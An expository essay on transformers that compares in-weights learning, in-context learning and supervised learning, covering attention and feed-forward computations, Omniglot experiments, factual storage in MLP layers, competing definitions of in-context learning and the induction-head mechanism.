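# In-Weights Learning, In-Context Learning and the Limits of the Comparison with Supervised Learning

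## Weights, context and supervised learning

In-weights learning and in-context learning are two ways a neural network can arrive at a correct answer. In in-weights learning, the network relies on what training has stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed afterwards. In in-context learning, it relies on its context, the material it receives along with the question, and its weights do not change. A model asked for the French word for cheese has to use its weights, while a model asked for an invented word has to use a glossary supplied with the request. Both terms come from research on the transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models.

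Researchers often explain in-weights and in-context learning by comparing them with supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples and then uses it to label new cases. One version of the comparison holds that in-weights learning is just supervised learning. A stronger version holds that in-context learning is also supervised learning, carried out inside the network while the weights stay fixed. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how a transformer computes and a definition of supervised learning precise enough to rule some things out.

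### From a prompt to a prediction

Take this prompt, which a French speaker would continue with *fromage*:

> bread: pain, milk: lait, cheese:

A language model works on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary made up mostly of short words and pieces of words. Phuong and Hutter (2022) explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that splitting text into single characters makes the sequences very long, while splitting it into whole words requires a very large vocabulary and leaves the model unable to handle new words. Using pieces such as "ing" or "pre" avoids both problems. For simplicity, we count each word and punctuation mark in the prompt as one token, for a total of ten.

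The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from a learned table and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The computation from tokens to prediction is called the forward pass, and the vectors it produces along the way are called activations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 96 layers and 175 billion weights.

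Each layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between positions. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the first transformer around attention and tested it on machine translation. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for that position. (The query vector is different from the query in the more usual sense, the item that needs an answer, which here is *cheese*.) *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) illustrates these vectors with a verb and its object. The verb's query vector in effect searches for a direct object, a noun's key vector marks the noun as a possible one, and the noun's value vector carries its content, such as "John".

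To find how much each position contributes, the head takes the dot product of the current query vector q with every key vector k, scales it by the square root of their dimension d, and converts the results into proportions that add up to one:

α_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

The output is the average of the value vectors weighted by those proportions, Σ_j α_j v_j. If the scaled scores at the last colon are 2 for *cheese* and 0 for each of two other tokens, and we ignore the rest, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the value vector for *cheese* gets about 79 per cent of the weight. A layer runs many heads in parallel. In language models such as GPT-3, a mask also sets the proportion for every later position to zero, so that no prediction can use text that comes after it.

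The other part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which treats each position separately. In the original design it computes

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are again weights. (GPT models use a smoother function in place of the maximum.) Both parts add their output to the vector already in place instead of overwriting it, so earlier information can survive to later layers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final colon into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model outputs a token, say *fromage*, appends it to the context and runs again for the next one.

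Nobody decides in advance what a given head should attend to. Training settles that, by way of many small corrections. Suppose that an early version of the model gives *fromage* a probability of 0.20. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of this probability, about 1.61. Software then works out, for every weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, ∇L(w), and the update is

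w ← w − η∇L(w)

with η a small step size. If *fromage* now gets 0.25, the loss has fallen to 1.39. Because the mask hides later text, a passage yields one such loss at each of its positions in a single pass. Pretraining, the long first training run of a language model, repeats this over an enormous body of text: 300 billion tokens for GPT-3.

### Two times at which information can enter

The word *fromage* does not occur in the prompt, so the model must have learned its connection with *cheese* during training and stored it in the weights. If the prompt is instead *blick: dax, milk: lait, blick:*, the answer has to come from the context, because *blick* and *dax* are invented words that the training text could not have paired. Attention can retrieve the answer, for instance through an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed.

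Information can therefore enter during training, when it changes the weights, or during use, when it changes only the activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same distinction between pretraining, which updates the parameters across many sequences, and prompting, which changes only the hidden states. A change to the weights affects every later use of the model, on any subject, while the activations that carried *dax* last only for the context in which it appeared. A new prompt starts from the same weights, with no trace of *dax*.

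The cheese prompt needs both sources, since the two worked pairs show that the task is translation into French and training supplied the French. Brown and colleagues measured such a combination by testing GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, without giving it any documents to consult. GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent correctly when the prompt gave only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one demonstration (a worked question and answer) and 71.2 per cent with more. The weights were identical in all three conditions, so the context accounts for the 6.9-point gain from the first to the last.

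The same material can often be supplied either during training or in the prompt. A developer with a list of English–French pairs can fine-tune the model on them, which means further gradient training on a small dataset, or can paste them into the prompt. In 2020, fine-tuning typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens held between 10 and 100. Context windows have since grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and in some systems to millions, so a prompt can now hold a dataset that would once have been large enough for fine-tuning. The two methods still differ in that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while prompting changes only its context.

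### What supervised learning assumes

The standard formal account is the one that von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, lay out. There is a space of inputs, such as emails, and a space of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". An unknown probability distribution P generates pairs of the two, and the learner receives n such pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_n, y_n). A loss function ℓ gives the cost of a prediction; in the simplest case it is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The aim is a function f with low risk, where the risk is the expected loss over everything P might produce:

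R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Since P is unknown, the learner cannot compute this. It can compute the average loss on the examples it has, the empirical risk. For a neural network f_w with weights w, training accordingly looks for

w* = argmin_w (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

and the result generalises well if its average loss on the examples lies close to its risk. Next-token prediction has this form if x is the preceding text and y the token that follows, with the text supplying its own labels.

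Five features of this setting bear on the comparison with weights and context.

1. There is one fixed target function. P stays the same throughout, so the relation between input and label is the same for the last example as for the first. Strictly, what is fixed is the probability of each label given the input. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf imagine guessing a person's sex from height: if only 60 per cent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, even the best possible classifier will be wrong about 40 per cent of them.

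2. The designer chooses the learning rule. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write the loss as depending on the weights and also on a second quantity, ω, which covers everything about how to learn, such as the optimiser and the family of functions. In conventional supervised learning ω is settled beforehand and the data determine only the weights.

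3. The examples come independently from P, so their order carries no information. Handwritten digits from many different writers meet this condition well enough. Chemical compounds that researchers have picked for testing because they looked promising do not. The order in which gradient training takes the examples can still nudge the final weights, but it tells the learner nothing about the target.

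4. After training, the weights hold everything the model needs, and the dataset can go. This is a feature of neural networks more than of supervised learning as such. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored examples, is just as supervised and has to keep its data.

5. Test inputs come from the training distribution. *Meta-Statistical Learning* (2025) gives this as the usual expectation and sets it against generalisation out of distribution, where new cases come from a different but related source. Users often want the latter too, but the basic theory does not promise it.

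Von Luxburg and Schölkopf define a learning algorithm as any procedure that takes in labelled data and returns a classifier, whether or not it uses gradients. A forward pass that did this with the demonstrations in a prompt would therefore qualify, even though it updates no weights. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates in-context learning from supervised learning on the ground that only supervised learning uses gradients to update parameters. This correctly describes ordinary practice with neural networks, but under the broader definition the comparison has to be settled on other grounds.

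Pretraining doesn't fully satisfy the assumptions either. Phuong and Hutter note that researchers conventionally treat samples as independent even for text, for practical reasons, and split articles that are too long into chunks. But consecutive chunks of an article are clearly not independent, and most of what there is to learn within a chunk is the order of its tokens.

### Learning to learn

Meta-learning gives up the assumption that the designer fixes the learning rule. A meta-learning system trains on many small tasks, each with its own little dataset, so that it gets better at learning the next one. Hospedales and colleagues, who trace the idea back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987, write the objective as

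min_ω E_{T∼p(T)} L(D; ω)

that is, find the way of learning ω that gives the lowest expected loss over tasks T, each with a dataset D, from a distribution of tasks p(T). An inner loop learns the individual task and an outer loop improves the inner one.

Their toy case is linear regression. A network g_ω receives a whole training set D and returns the coefficients of a linear function. The outer loop adjusts ω to reduce the squared error (x·g_ω(D) − y)² on further points from the same task. After this slow optimisation, called meta-training, the network learns a new regression task in a single forward computation.

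Classification works similarly, provided that the network cannot memorise the labels. Designers therefore reshuffle them between training sequences. A written character may be labelled 0 in one sequence and 1 in the next, so the weights have no stable pairing to store and the network must work out the answer from the examples in the current sequence. For the test, the experimenter freezes the weights and presents examples from a new task. The learning procedure inside the network need not resemble the gradient descent that produced it. *From Frege to chatGPT* points out that it may learn at a different speed and favour different kinds of solution.

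A 2023 experiment by Lake and Baroni showed a limit to in-context learning. They trained a transformer on a range of tasks that each required it to recombine known instructions in new ways. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on new tasks of this sort but failed on kinds of problem that the training tasks had not included. The assumption that test cases come from the training distribution still applied, but to tasks rather than individual examples.

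Nobody prepares such tasks for an ordinary language model. Brown and colleagues proposed that text contains them anyway, because a single passage often repeats the same small task several times, as a list of translations does, and a model that picks up the pattern predicts the rest of the passage better. On this view pretraining is the outer loop, and the inner loop runs within each forward pass. (Usage varies: *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the pretrained model as the inner loop and has the examples in the prompt guide the outer one.)

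### Where the two names came from

The GPT-3 paper brought the term "in-context learning" into general use as the name for that inner loop. Researchers had sometimes spoken of "zero-shot transfer", but Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid that phrase because a prompt with several demonstrations does not provide zero examples. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task at the moment of use or recognises one from training, and their discussion of limitations placed these possibilities on a spectrum. They thought the model probably learned from scratch to unscramble words and use newly defined nonsense words, but that its ability to translate must have come from pretraining. The prompts *blick: dax* and *cheese: fromage* are therefore far apart on that spectrum, though both count as in-context learning in the paper's sense.

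Two years later, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used the term "in-weights learning" for what competes with in-context learning: slow learning that takes many examples and works through gradient updates. The paper called this the standard setting for supervised learning, which invites the objection that the new term only renames it. The experiments tested each kind of learning separately. To measure in-context learning, the researchers showed the model unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels, so stored pairings could not help. To measure in-weights learning, they asked about a familiar character that did not appear in the context.

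Researchers still use both names and this way of testing. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trains a two-layer transformer on pairs of tokens and tracks its progress with two probes. One uses only rare tokens, so the model must find the pair in the context. The other uses only common tokens and removes the pair from the context, so the answer can come only from the weights.

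## What counts as in-weights learning

Researchers use "in-weights learning" in three senses. It can mean the process by which gradient updates change the weights, anything a model stores in its weights, or a strategy of answering from the query alone, without needing support from the rest of the context. All three senses apply when a model is asked for the French word for cheese and answers *fromage*, which is probably why people seldom separate them.

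Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, first describe in-weights learning as a process, standard learning through weight updates, and later treat it as a strategy with its own test. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, focus on where information is stored, contrasting information that training put in the weights with information in the input.

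The experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that the choice of sense matters, because all of the network's learning was in-weights in the process sense but almost none of it was in the strategy sense. They trained a two-layer transformer by gradient descent to label handwritten characters, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The network learned everything through weight updates, yet it scored barely above chance when the researchers removed all help from the context. It had come to rely on a mixed strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning, which uses a stored pairing to choose among the labels present in the context.

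### The ability to use context is stored in the weights

A network has to learn how to use its context, and it stores this knowledge in its weights, like everything else it learns in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a very small case. A transformer reads a list of items and their labels, then gives the label of one of the items. The items and labels are random vectors, new in every sequence, so storing any particular pairing in its weights would be useless.

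If each vector has D components, the simplified version of this network has 28D² weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, and they found in experiments that three of the 19 do the work:

- One makes each label attend to the item just before it, so that the label's position now carries a copy of its item.
- Another makes the query attend to the label whose copied item matches the query.
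- The last outputs that label.

Together these form an induction head. The three numbers encode a procedure for looking items up, but no information about any item. At the start of training all three are zero, and the network cannot use the list. Gradient descent produces the procedure and the weights store it, so in-context learning depends on in-weights learning both as a process and as storage.

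Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, build the same point into a mathematical model. (Bryan Chan led this work; the two 2022 papers are Stephanie Chan's.) The model contains two predictors. The in-weight predictor g(x; w) receives only the query x. The in-context predictor h also receives L labelled examples and averages their labels, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query:

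h ≈ Σ_l s_l y_l, where s_l = exp(−‖x_l − x‖_A) / Σ_j exp(−‖x_j − x‖_A)

The full version adds a small constant so that no label has probability zero. The matrix A, which determines what counts as a resemblance, consists of trained weights. Both predictors therefore have weights trained with the same loss, but they differ in what information they can use when making a prediction.

Only the strategy sense, then, contrasts clearly with in-context learning. It also suggests a test, that an in-weights answer should stay the same when the rest of the context changes. Language models can usually meet this test only approximately, because some of the context is needed to specify the question.

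### Two test sequences

Stephanie Chan's group had already measured the contrast in two ways in the 2022 experiments that introduced the term. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight labelled images, followed by a query image for the model to label. Each character's label was a fixed number.

In many of these sequences, the query's character also appeared three times among the eight images. A model could then either remember the label from earlier training or copy it from the context, so a correct answer during training didn't show which strategy it had used. Telling the two apart required sequences in which only one strategy could work.

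In the in-weights test, all nine characters in the sequence are different, so the query's character does not appear in the context. The characters appeared in training and keep the same labels. There are about 1,600 labels to choose from, so a random guess is right about 0.06 per cent of the time.

To test in-context learning, the researchers took two characters that the model had never seen and showed each one four times in the context. For each sequence, they randomly labeled one character 0 and the other 1. The query was one of the same two characters. Pairings stored during training may even hurt performance on this test, because 0 and 1 had belonged to other characters then. The researchers compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so chance was 1/2 and a model could not beat it just by repeating a label from the context.

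The two accuracies can't be compared directly, because a score of 50 per cent equals chance on the in-context test but is 800 times chance on the in-weights test. Neither score shows which strategy a model uses when both are available. To test this, Singh and colleagues added a sequence in which two familiar characters appear with their labels swapped, so that the context supports one answer and the stored pairing supports the other. Chan and colleagues used their two tests mainly to find out how the training data shift a model from one strategy to the other.

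### Supervised learning under another name?

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) state bluntly in an appendix to *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer* that "In-weights learning is a rename for regular supervised learning." They give no argument there, but they do in the introduction, where they write a supervised prediction as f_w(x) and an in-context prediction as f_{w,s}(x), with s standing for the examples in the context. Removing s leaves supervised learning.

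The 2022 Omniglot paper more mildly calls this "the standard setting for supervised learning", which allows for in-weights learning in other settings too.

For an image classifier with fixed labels, Fu and colleagues are right, or very nearly right. Suppose the classifier sees Omniglot characters one at a time. Each character always has the same correct label, and the designer has chosen the loss and the optimiser. The training images come in random order, so their sequence carries no information. The designer can delete them after training, and the test uses more drawings of the same characters. This setup has all five features of supervised learning, and the model has no context to use.

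The 2024 model by Chan and colleagues makes the resemblance exact. In its simplest form, the in-weight predictor is a table with one row for each possible input. Suppose that there are C labels and that input x has occurred N_x times, N_i of them with label i. A nearly optimal entry for label i is then

(N_i + 1/2) / (N_x + C/2)

With ten labels, each starts at 0.10. After nine examples that all carry the same label, the entry for that label is 9.5/14, or 0.68, and after 99 it is 0.96. This is ordinary supervised learning by counting, and it also shows why in-weights learning needs many examples. (Such a table is a poor supervised learner in one respect: it can only guess about an input that it has never seen, whereas a neural network can use what it has learned about similar ones.)

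In-weights learning can't be equated with supervised learning when the training examples come with a useful context. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the characters had fixed labels and the network trained on an ordinary classification loss, but it hardly acquired the pure in-weights strategy. Supervised learning is a way of training a model, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the in-weights strategy to answer. Fu and colleagues could reply that "regular" supervised learning has no context examples, but that would make their claim true more or less by definition.

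Defining x is harder for language models. The targets come from the text itself, and x is usually everything before the target. This x includes the context, so f_w(x) describes both copying *dax* from the prompt and recalling *fromage* from training. The formula was meant to single out in-weights learning, but it also covers in-context learning. To separate the two, one would have to divide the text into a query and a context, but ordinary prose has no marked boundary between them.

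The data are also unlike a typical supervised dataset, in which, as Chan and colleagues point out, the classes recur evenly and keep their labels. (Engineers often rebalance such datasets to make them more even still.) Word frequencies roughly follow a Zipfian distribution,

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

where x is now a word's rank and α is close to 1 for natural languages. The most common word is therefore about a thousand times as frequent as the thousandth. Rare words tend to cluster in a few passages, so the examples are far from independent. And a word such as "bank" has several meanings, with the surrounding text deciding between them. The probability of the next token given the whole preceding text may well be fixed, as supervised learning requires, but the right answer given the query alone often is not. Chan and colleagues place natural data somewhere between a supervised dataset and the data of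 meta-training, where labels change with every sequence.

The designer of a language model still chooses the learning rule that updates its weights, but training also builds procedures, such as the induction head, that learn from the context. A single update can both store an association in the weights and improve these procedures. Suppose a passage contains *cheese: fromage* twice. At the second *fromage*, the model can lower its loss by strengthening the link between the two words in its weights or by getting better at copying from earlier in the passage, and the gradient may push it towards both. In the 2024 model, each observed loss adjusts the in-weight predictor, the in-context predictor and the rule for choosing between them. A classifier that sees one image at a time can learn only the link between image and label, because it has no earlier examples in its input to copy from.

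The remaining two features give mixed results. The weights do hold everything that an in-weights answer needs, since that is what makes it one. The assumption that test inputs resemble training inputs is shakier, because users put questions in forms that the training text may never have used, and stored facts do not always survive the change. (In the reversal curse, for example, a model that has learned a fact in one direction fails to produce it in the other.)

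The claim that "in-weights learning" is a new name for supervised learning fits a classifier well but a language model badly. In a language model, next-token training produces both in-weights learning and the ability to learn in context. Calling only the first "supervised learning" would hide the fact that both come from the same loss.

### How feed-forward layers store facts

Training must put the link between *cheese* and *fromage* somewhere, and most of the evidence points to the feed-forward layers, which researchers also call MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper, sets out the usual way of reading them. The layer's formula can take the form

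FFN(x) = Σ_i φ(x·k_i + b_i) v_i + b

where φ is the layer's nonlinear function, k_i is the i-th column of the first weight matrix and v_i the i-th row of the second. Each hidden unit compares the incoming vector x with its key k_i and, to the extent that they match, adds its value v_i to the output. Attention also works with keys and values, but it computes them from the tokens in the context. Those of a feed-forward layer are weights, and they are the same for every prompt.

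*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which a model must supply "basketball" at the end of a sentence about Michael Jordan. An attention head first carries information about *Michael* to the position of *Jordan*. Feed-forward layers there combine the two names into a representation of the person and add his sport to it. Another attention head then carries the sport to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared attention with feed-forward layers by disabling them, and found that the feed-forward layers contributed more to predicting factual tokens.

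How can one matrix hold many facts without mixing them up? Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start from an old model of associative memory, the Hebbian memory. It stores each fact as the product of a value vector and a key vector and adds the products together:

W = Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ

Suppose W holds two facts, France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, and all the vectors have length one. If the two keys are at right angles, multiplying W by the key for France gives exactly the vector for Paris. If the keys overlap, with a dot product of 0.3, the result is the vector for Paris plus 0.3 times the vector for Tokyo. When the two value vectors are at right angles, this result has a dot product of 1 with Paris and 0.3 with Tokyo. Garcia and colleagues call the difference, here 0.7, the margin, and they count a fact as stored if its margin over every other candidate is positive.

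They prove that a feed-forward layer is equivalent, on the examples it has stored, to a Hebbian memory that first transforms its keys. They also construct such a layer directly, without training it. For F facts, a hidden layer of width m and vectors of dimension d that point evenly in all directions, the smallest margin is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md))

with C a constant. The 1 is the signal from the right fact and the rest is interference from the others. Since md is proportional to the number of weights, the number of facts that fit grows almost in step with the size of the layer, which is about the best that any method of storage could do.

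When Garcia and colleagues placed a fact-storing layer behind a trained attention layer, the combination was reliable in practice only when the margins were well above zero, because the key from the attention layer is slightly noisy. They also edited a small transformer's stored facts by replacing its feed-forward layer with another. This changed the intended facts and left the rest almost untouched, while earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30 per cent when changing a tenth of the facts.

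Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of whole models by training them on random data, which has no patterns to learn. They found that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, their largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, could hold about 675 megabytes. When they trained models on text and the dataset exceeded the models' capacity, the models memorised less of the individual examples and began to generalise. In-weights learning therefore includes generalisation as well as memorisation.

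Large language models retrieve facts less tidily than the constructed layers do. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In some layers they replaced the model's activations for Merkel with its activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", Merkel's activations in those layers were not necessary. No single layer held the answer. On average, the name had to pass through about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input embedding. Roughly 80 per cent of the facts also had a second, longer route through a different set of layers.

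Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view of facts as stored in specific feed-forward layers is "simplistic and misleading". Their method treats each layer as a unit, including its attention, so their results are stronger evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in one place than against the idea that feed-forward weights store it. They also leave open whether the models use the longer routes when no one intervenes.

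*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 facts for each. The network stored the facts in the embedding table, which gives every token its initial vector. A subject's vector was roughly a sum of its attributes, and the feed-forward network picked out the attribute needed to answer the question. To test this, the researchers invented new facts and rewrote only the subjects' vectors, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which would have been impossible if the feed-forward network were a table of the old facts.

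In five pretrained language models, the same researchers could often read an attribute directly from a subject's vector. For facts about people, their success score (1 would mean the right answer always ranked first) rose from 0.44 at the input embedding to 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually past the middle of the network. This suggests that the embeddings hold part of the information and later layers add more, though the evidence is only correlational. The embedding table also consists of trained weights, so the two accounts differ on which weights store a fact, but neither places the fact in the context.

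Attention layers can also store pairings. Singh and colleagues' transformer had no feed-forward layers, and its attention heads learned the labels of 12,800 characters. In models with both kinds of layer, the two seem to have somewhat different roles. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) found that cutting back certain weights, particularly in feed-forward layers, can make a model better at reasoning from its context.

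## What counts as in-context learning

If an in-weights answer is one that stays the same when the rest of the context changes, in-context learning should cover the answers that change. Many researchers use the term only for cases where the prompt contains worked examples of a task. Both definitions include the *blick: dax* example, but only the broader one includes most of what people now do with language models.

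### A narrow definition and a broad one

Dong and colleagues state the narrow definition formally. The model receives a query x and a context C = {I, s(x₁, y₁), …, s(x_k, y_k)}, in which s writes each demonstration out as text and I is an optional instruction. A scoring function f rates every candidate answer y_j, and the prediction is the one with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax_j f(y_j, C, x)

In the prompt *bread: pain, milk: lait, cheese:*, k is 2 and there is no instruction.

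The broad definition is based on the fact that language models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the loss falls from 2.8 to 2.4, the score is −0.4, and the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on geometric average. The language and the type of document are usually clear by the 50th token, so the score mainly reflects what the model gets from the text after that. Its drawback, which Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't distinguish between different uses of context.

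Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, turn this idea into a definition by comparing two ideal predictors. One has everything so far, o₁ to o_t, and the other has only the current item o_t and its position t. Context matters in a set of sequences if the first has the lower expected loss:

E[L(π*(o₁, …, o_t))] < E[L(π*(o_t, t))]

where π* is the best predictor possible with the information in brackets. The second predictor gets the position because otherwise reciting the alphabet would count, although anyone who knows that it is time for the seventh letter can say "g" without having heard the first six. Lampinen and colleagues propose that training on any sequences that satisfy the inequality will produce in-context learning of some kind.

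*Nested Learning* (2025) also supports a broad definition and presents it as the original one. It argues that the GPT-3 paper's definition applied to language models of any design, and that later theory narrowed it to transformers trained to predict the next token.

The definitions come apart on quite ordinary prompts:

| Prompt | Has demonstrations | Mapping is new to the model | Context improves the prediction |
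|---|---|---|---|
| *blick: dax, milk: lait, blick:* | yes | yes | yes |
| *bread: pain, milk: lait, cheese:* | yes | no | yes |
| "Translate English to French. cheese:" | no | no | yes |
| A pasted tenancy agreement and a question about the notice period | no | no, but the facts are new | yes |

The translation prompt shows that the narrow definition combines two definitions. The prompt qualifies if demonstrations are enough, but not if the model has to learn a new mapping from them, because the model could already translate into French. The formula above doesn't distinguish between the two, since it describes the format of the input and leaves out what the weights already contain. The Omniglot test was stricter because it used unfamiliar characters and random labels, so a model could pass only by learning a new mapping.

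A plain instruction can do the same job without any demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Reynolds and McDonell told the model that a "masterful French translator" was about to translate the phrase. This worked better than simple prompts with demonstrations. It would be strange to count those prompts as in-context learning but exclude the instruction that outperformed them.

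The pasted agreement is the oddest omission from the narrow definition. It sets no task and contains no labels, but it gives the model information that no training run could have provided. In that respect, the model learns more from it than from either translation prompt. Any contrast with in-weights learning therefore needs the broad definition, because under the narrow one an answer based on the agreement would count as neither in-context nor in-weights learning.

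The broad definition has the opposite problem of including too much. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the verb "feed" is plural because of a noun four words earlier, and neural networks could already handle such agreement in 1991. Even a model that only counts short runs of words uses some context. Olsson and colleagues admit that predicting later items from earlier ones is what sequence models are for.

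### Does it deserve the word "learning"?

Lampinen and colleagues accept that their definition may seem to make the term meaningless. They start by arguing, as few people would dispute, that a model has learned something if a prompt defines a truly new word and the model then uses the definition correctly. They think it is a small step from there to a text that introduces Alex, who has a pet snake, and Blake, who has a pet hamster, and later requires the reader to remember who has which pet.

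The step is small when the people are new to the model. It is larger for verb agreement, where the context only selects between two forms that the weights already supply. Lampinen and colleagues answer a similar worry about words with several meanings, such as "bank". They point out that classic meta-learning experiments also reuse a handful of labels, and networks trained on them still acquire a general ability to learn from context. But they don't claim that everything on the spectrum is equally impressive. They want researchers to ask how far a model can go beyond its training in what it learns, how it receives the information, and how it applies the result. Researchers might, for example, test whether a model that infers a function from examples with whole numbers can apply it to fractions or letters.

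De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, takes a formal definition and tests models against it. The definition is a version of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework in learning theory. A learner f sees examples from a distribution P. It has learned the task if, for a new dataset E from any distribution Q over the same inputs,

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

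so that its error is probably small even when Q differs from P. As with von Luxburg and Schölkopf's definition, the learner need not update any weights, so the remaining question is how well a frozen language model does.

De Wynter gave four models nine tasks built from artificial strings, mazes and similar material, with up to 100 demonstrations, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. With the best prompt for the task, the models averaged 94 per cent accuracy at deciding whether a string contained the sequence *abcabb*. They averaged 80 per cent at deciding whether a binary string had an even number of zeros, and only 61 per cent at deciding whether the second half of a string was the first half reversed, where guessing would give 50. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than the handful in a typical prompt.

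In one variation, De Wynter replaced the instruction with random words. Accuracy started low, sometimes at zero, but with enough demonstrations it nearly matched the accuracy with a proper instruction, so the demonstrations must have conveyed the task. However, accuracy fell as the test items moved away from the distribution of the demonstrations, and it fell most when the prompt asked for intermediate reasoning steps. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, though not a robust one.

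The second half of that verdict rests on a demanding standard. In the usual form of PAC learning, as in ordinary supervised learning, the test cases come from the same distribution as the examples. De Wynter's conventional baselines, which included decision trees and small neural networks, also got worse under the shift in every task but one, so this kind of brittleness doesn't separate in-context learning from supervised learning. A small network did beat the language models on counting zeros, 95 per cent to 80, but it had 2,000 training examples and they had at most 100, so that result doesn't separate the two either. The language models were also old, and included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expected them to do better.

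### The induction head, step by step

Accuracy figures can't show how a network with fixed weights learns from its input. Researchers know the mechanism in detail for copying, the simplest case. For example, after the sequence *blick dax milk lait blick*, which has the form A B … A, the next token should be *dax*. An induction head, which does this kind of copying, needs two attention heads in different layers.

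The head in the earlier layer attends, at every position, to the position just before it, and adds a copy of that token to the vector already in place. Each token then carries a mark of its predecessor:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | blick | dax | milk | lait | blick |
| Mark from the earlier layer | none | after *blick* | after *dax* | after *milk* | after *lait* |

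At position 5, the head in the later layer forms its query vector from the current token, *blick*. It forms its key vectors from the marks, and only position 2 has the mark "after *blick*", so the query matches the key there. If the scaled score is 4 at position 2 and 0 at the other four positions, position 2 receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 4), or 93 per cent, of the attention. The value vector at that position carries the token *dax*, and the head's output raises the score for *dax* as the next token.

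A single attention layer can't do this. In the first layer, the vector for *dax* contains only *dax* and its position, not the token before it, so a query for *blick* would find the earlier *blick* instead of the token after it. Consistent with this, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only transformers with two layers but not in those with one.

Circuits are hard to identify from the weights of large models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. They analysed 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. During a short period early in training, induction heads formed and the in-context learning score improved sharply. Changes to the architecture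 that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the score improved. In small models, switching off induction heads at test time removed much of the in-context learning.

They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models too, through a looser match where A and B need only resemble the earlier pair. They stressed that their evidence for this was mainly correlational. Later work confirmed that large models have such heads but did not settle how much in-context learning they explain. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured how much attention each head in Llama-3-8B gives to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. About 3 per cent of its 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more, and some as high as 0.98.

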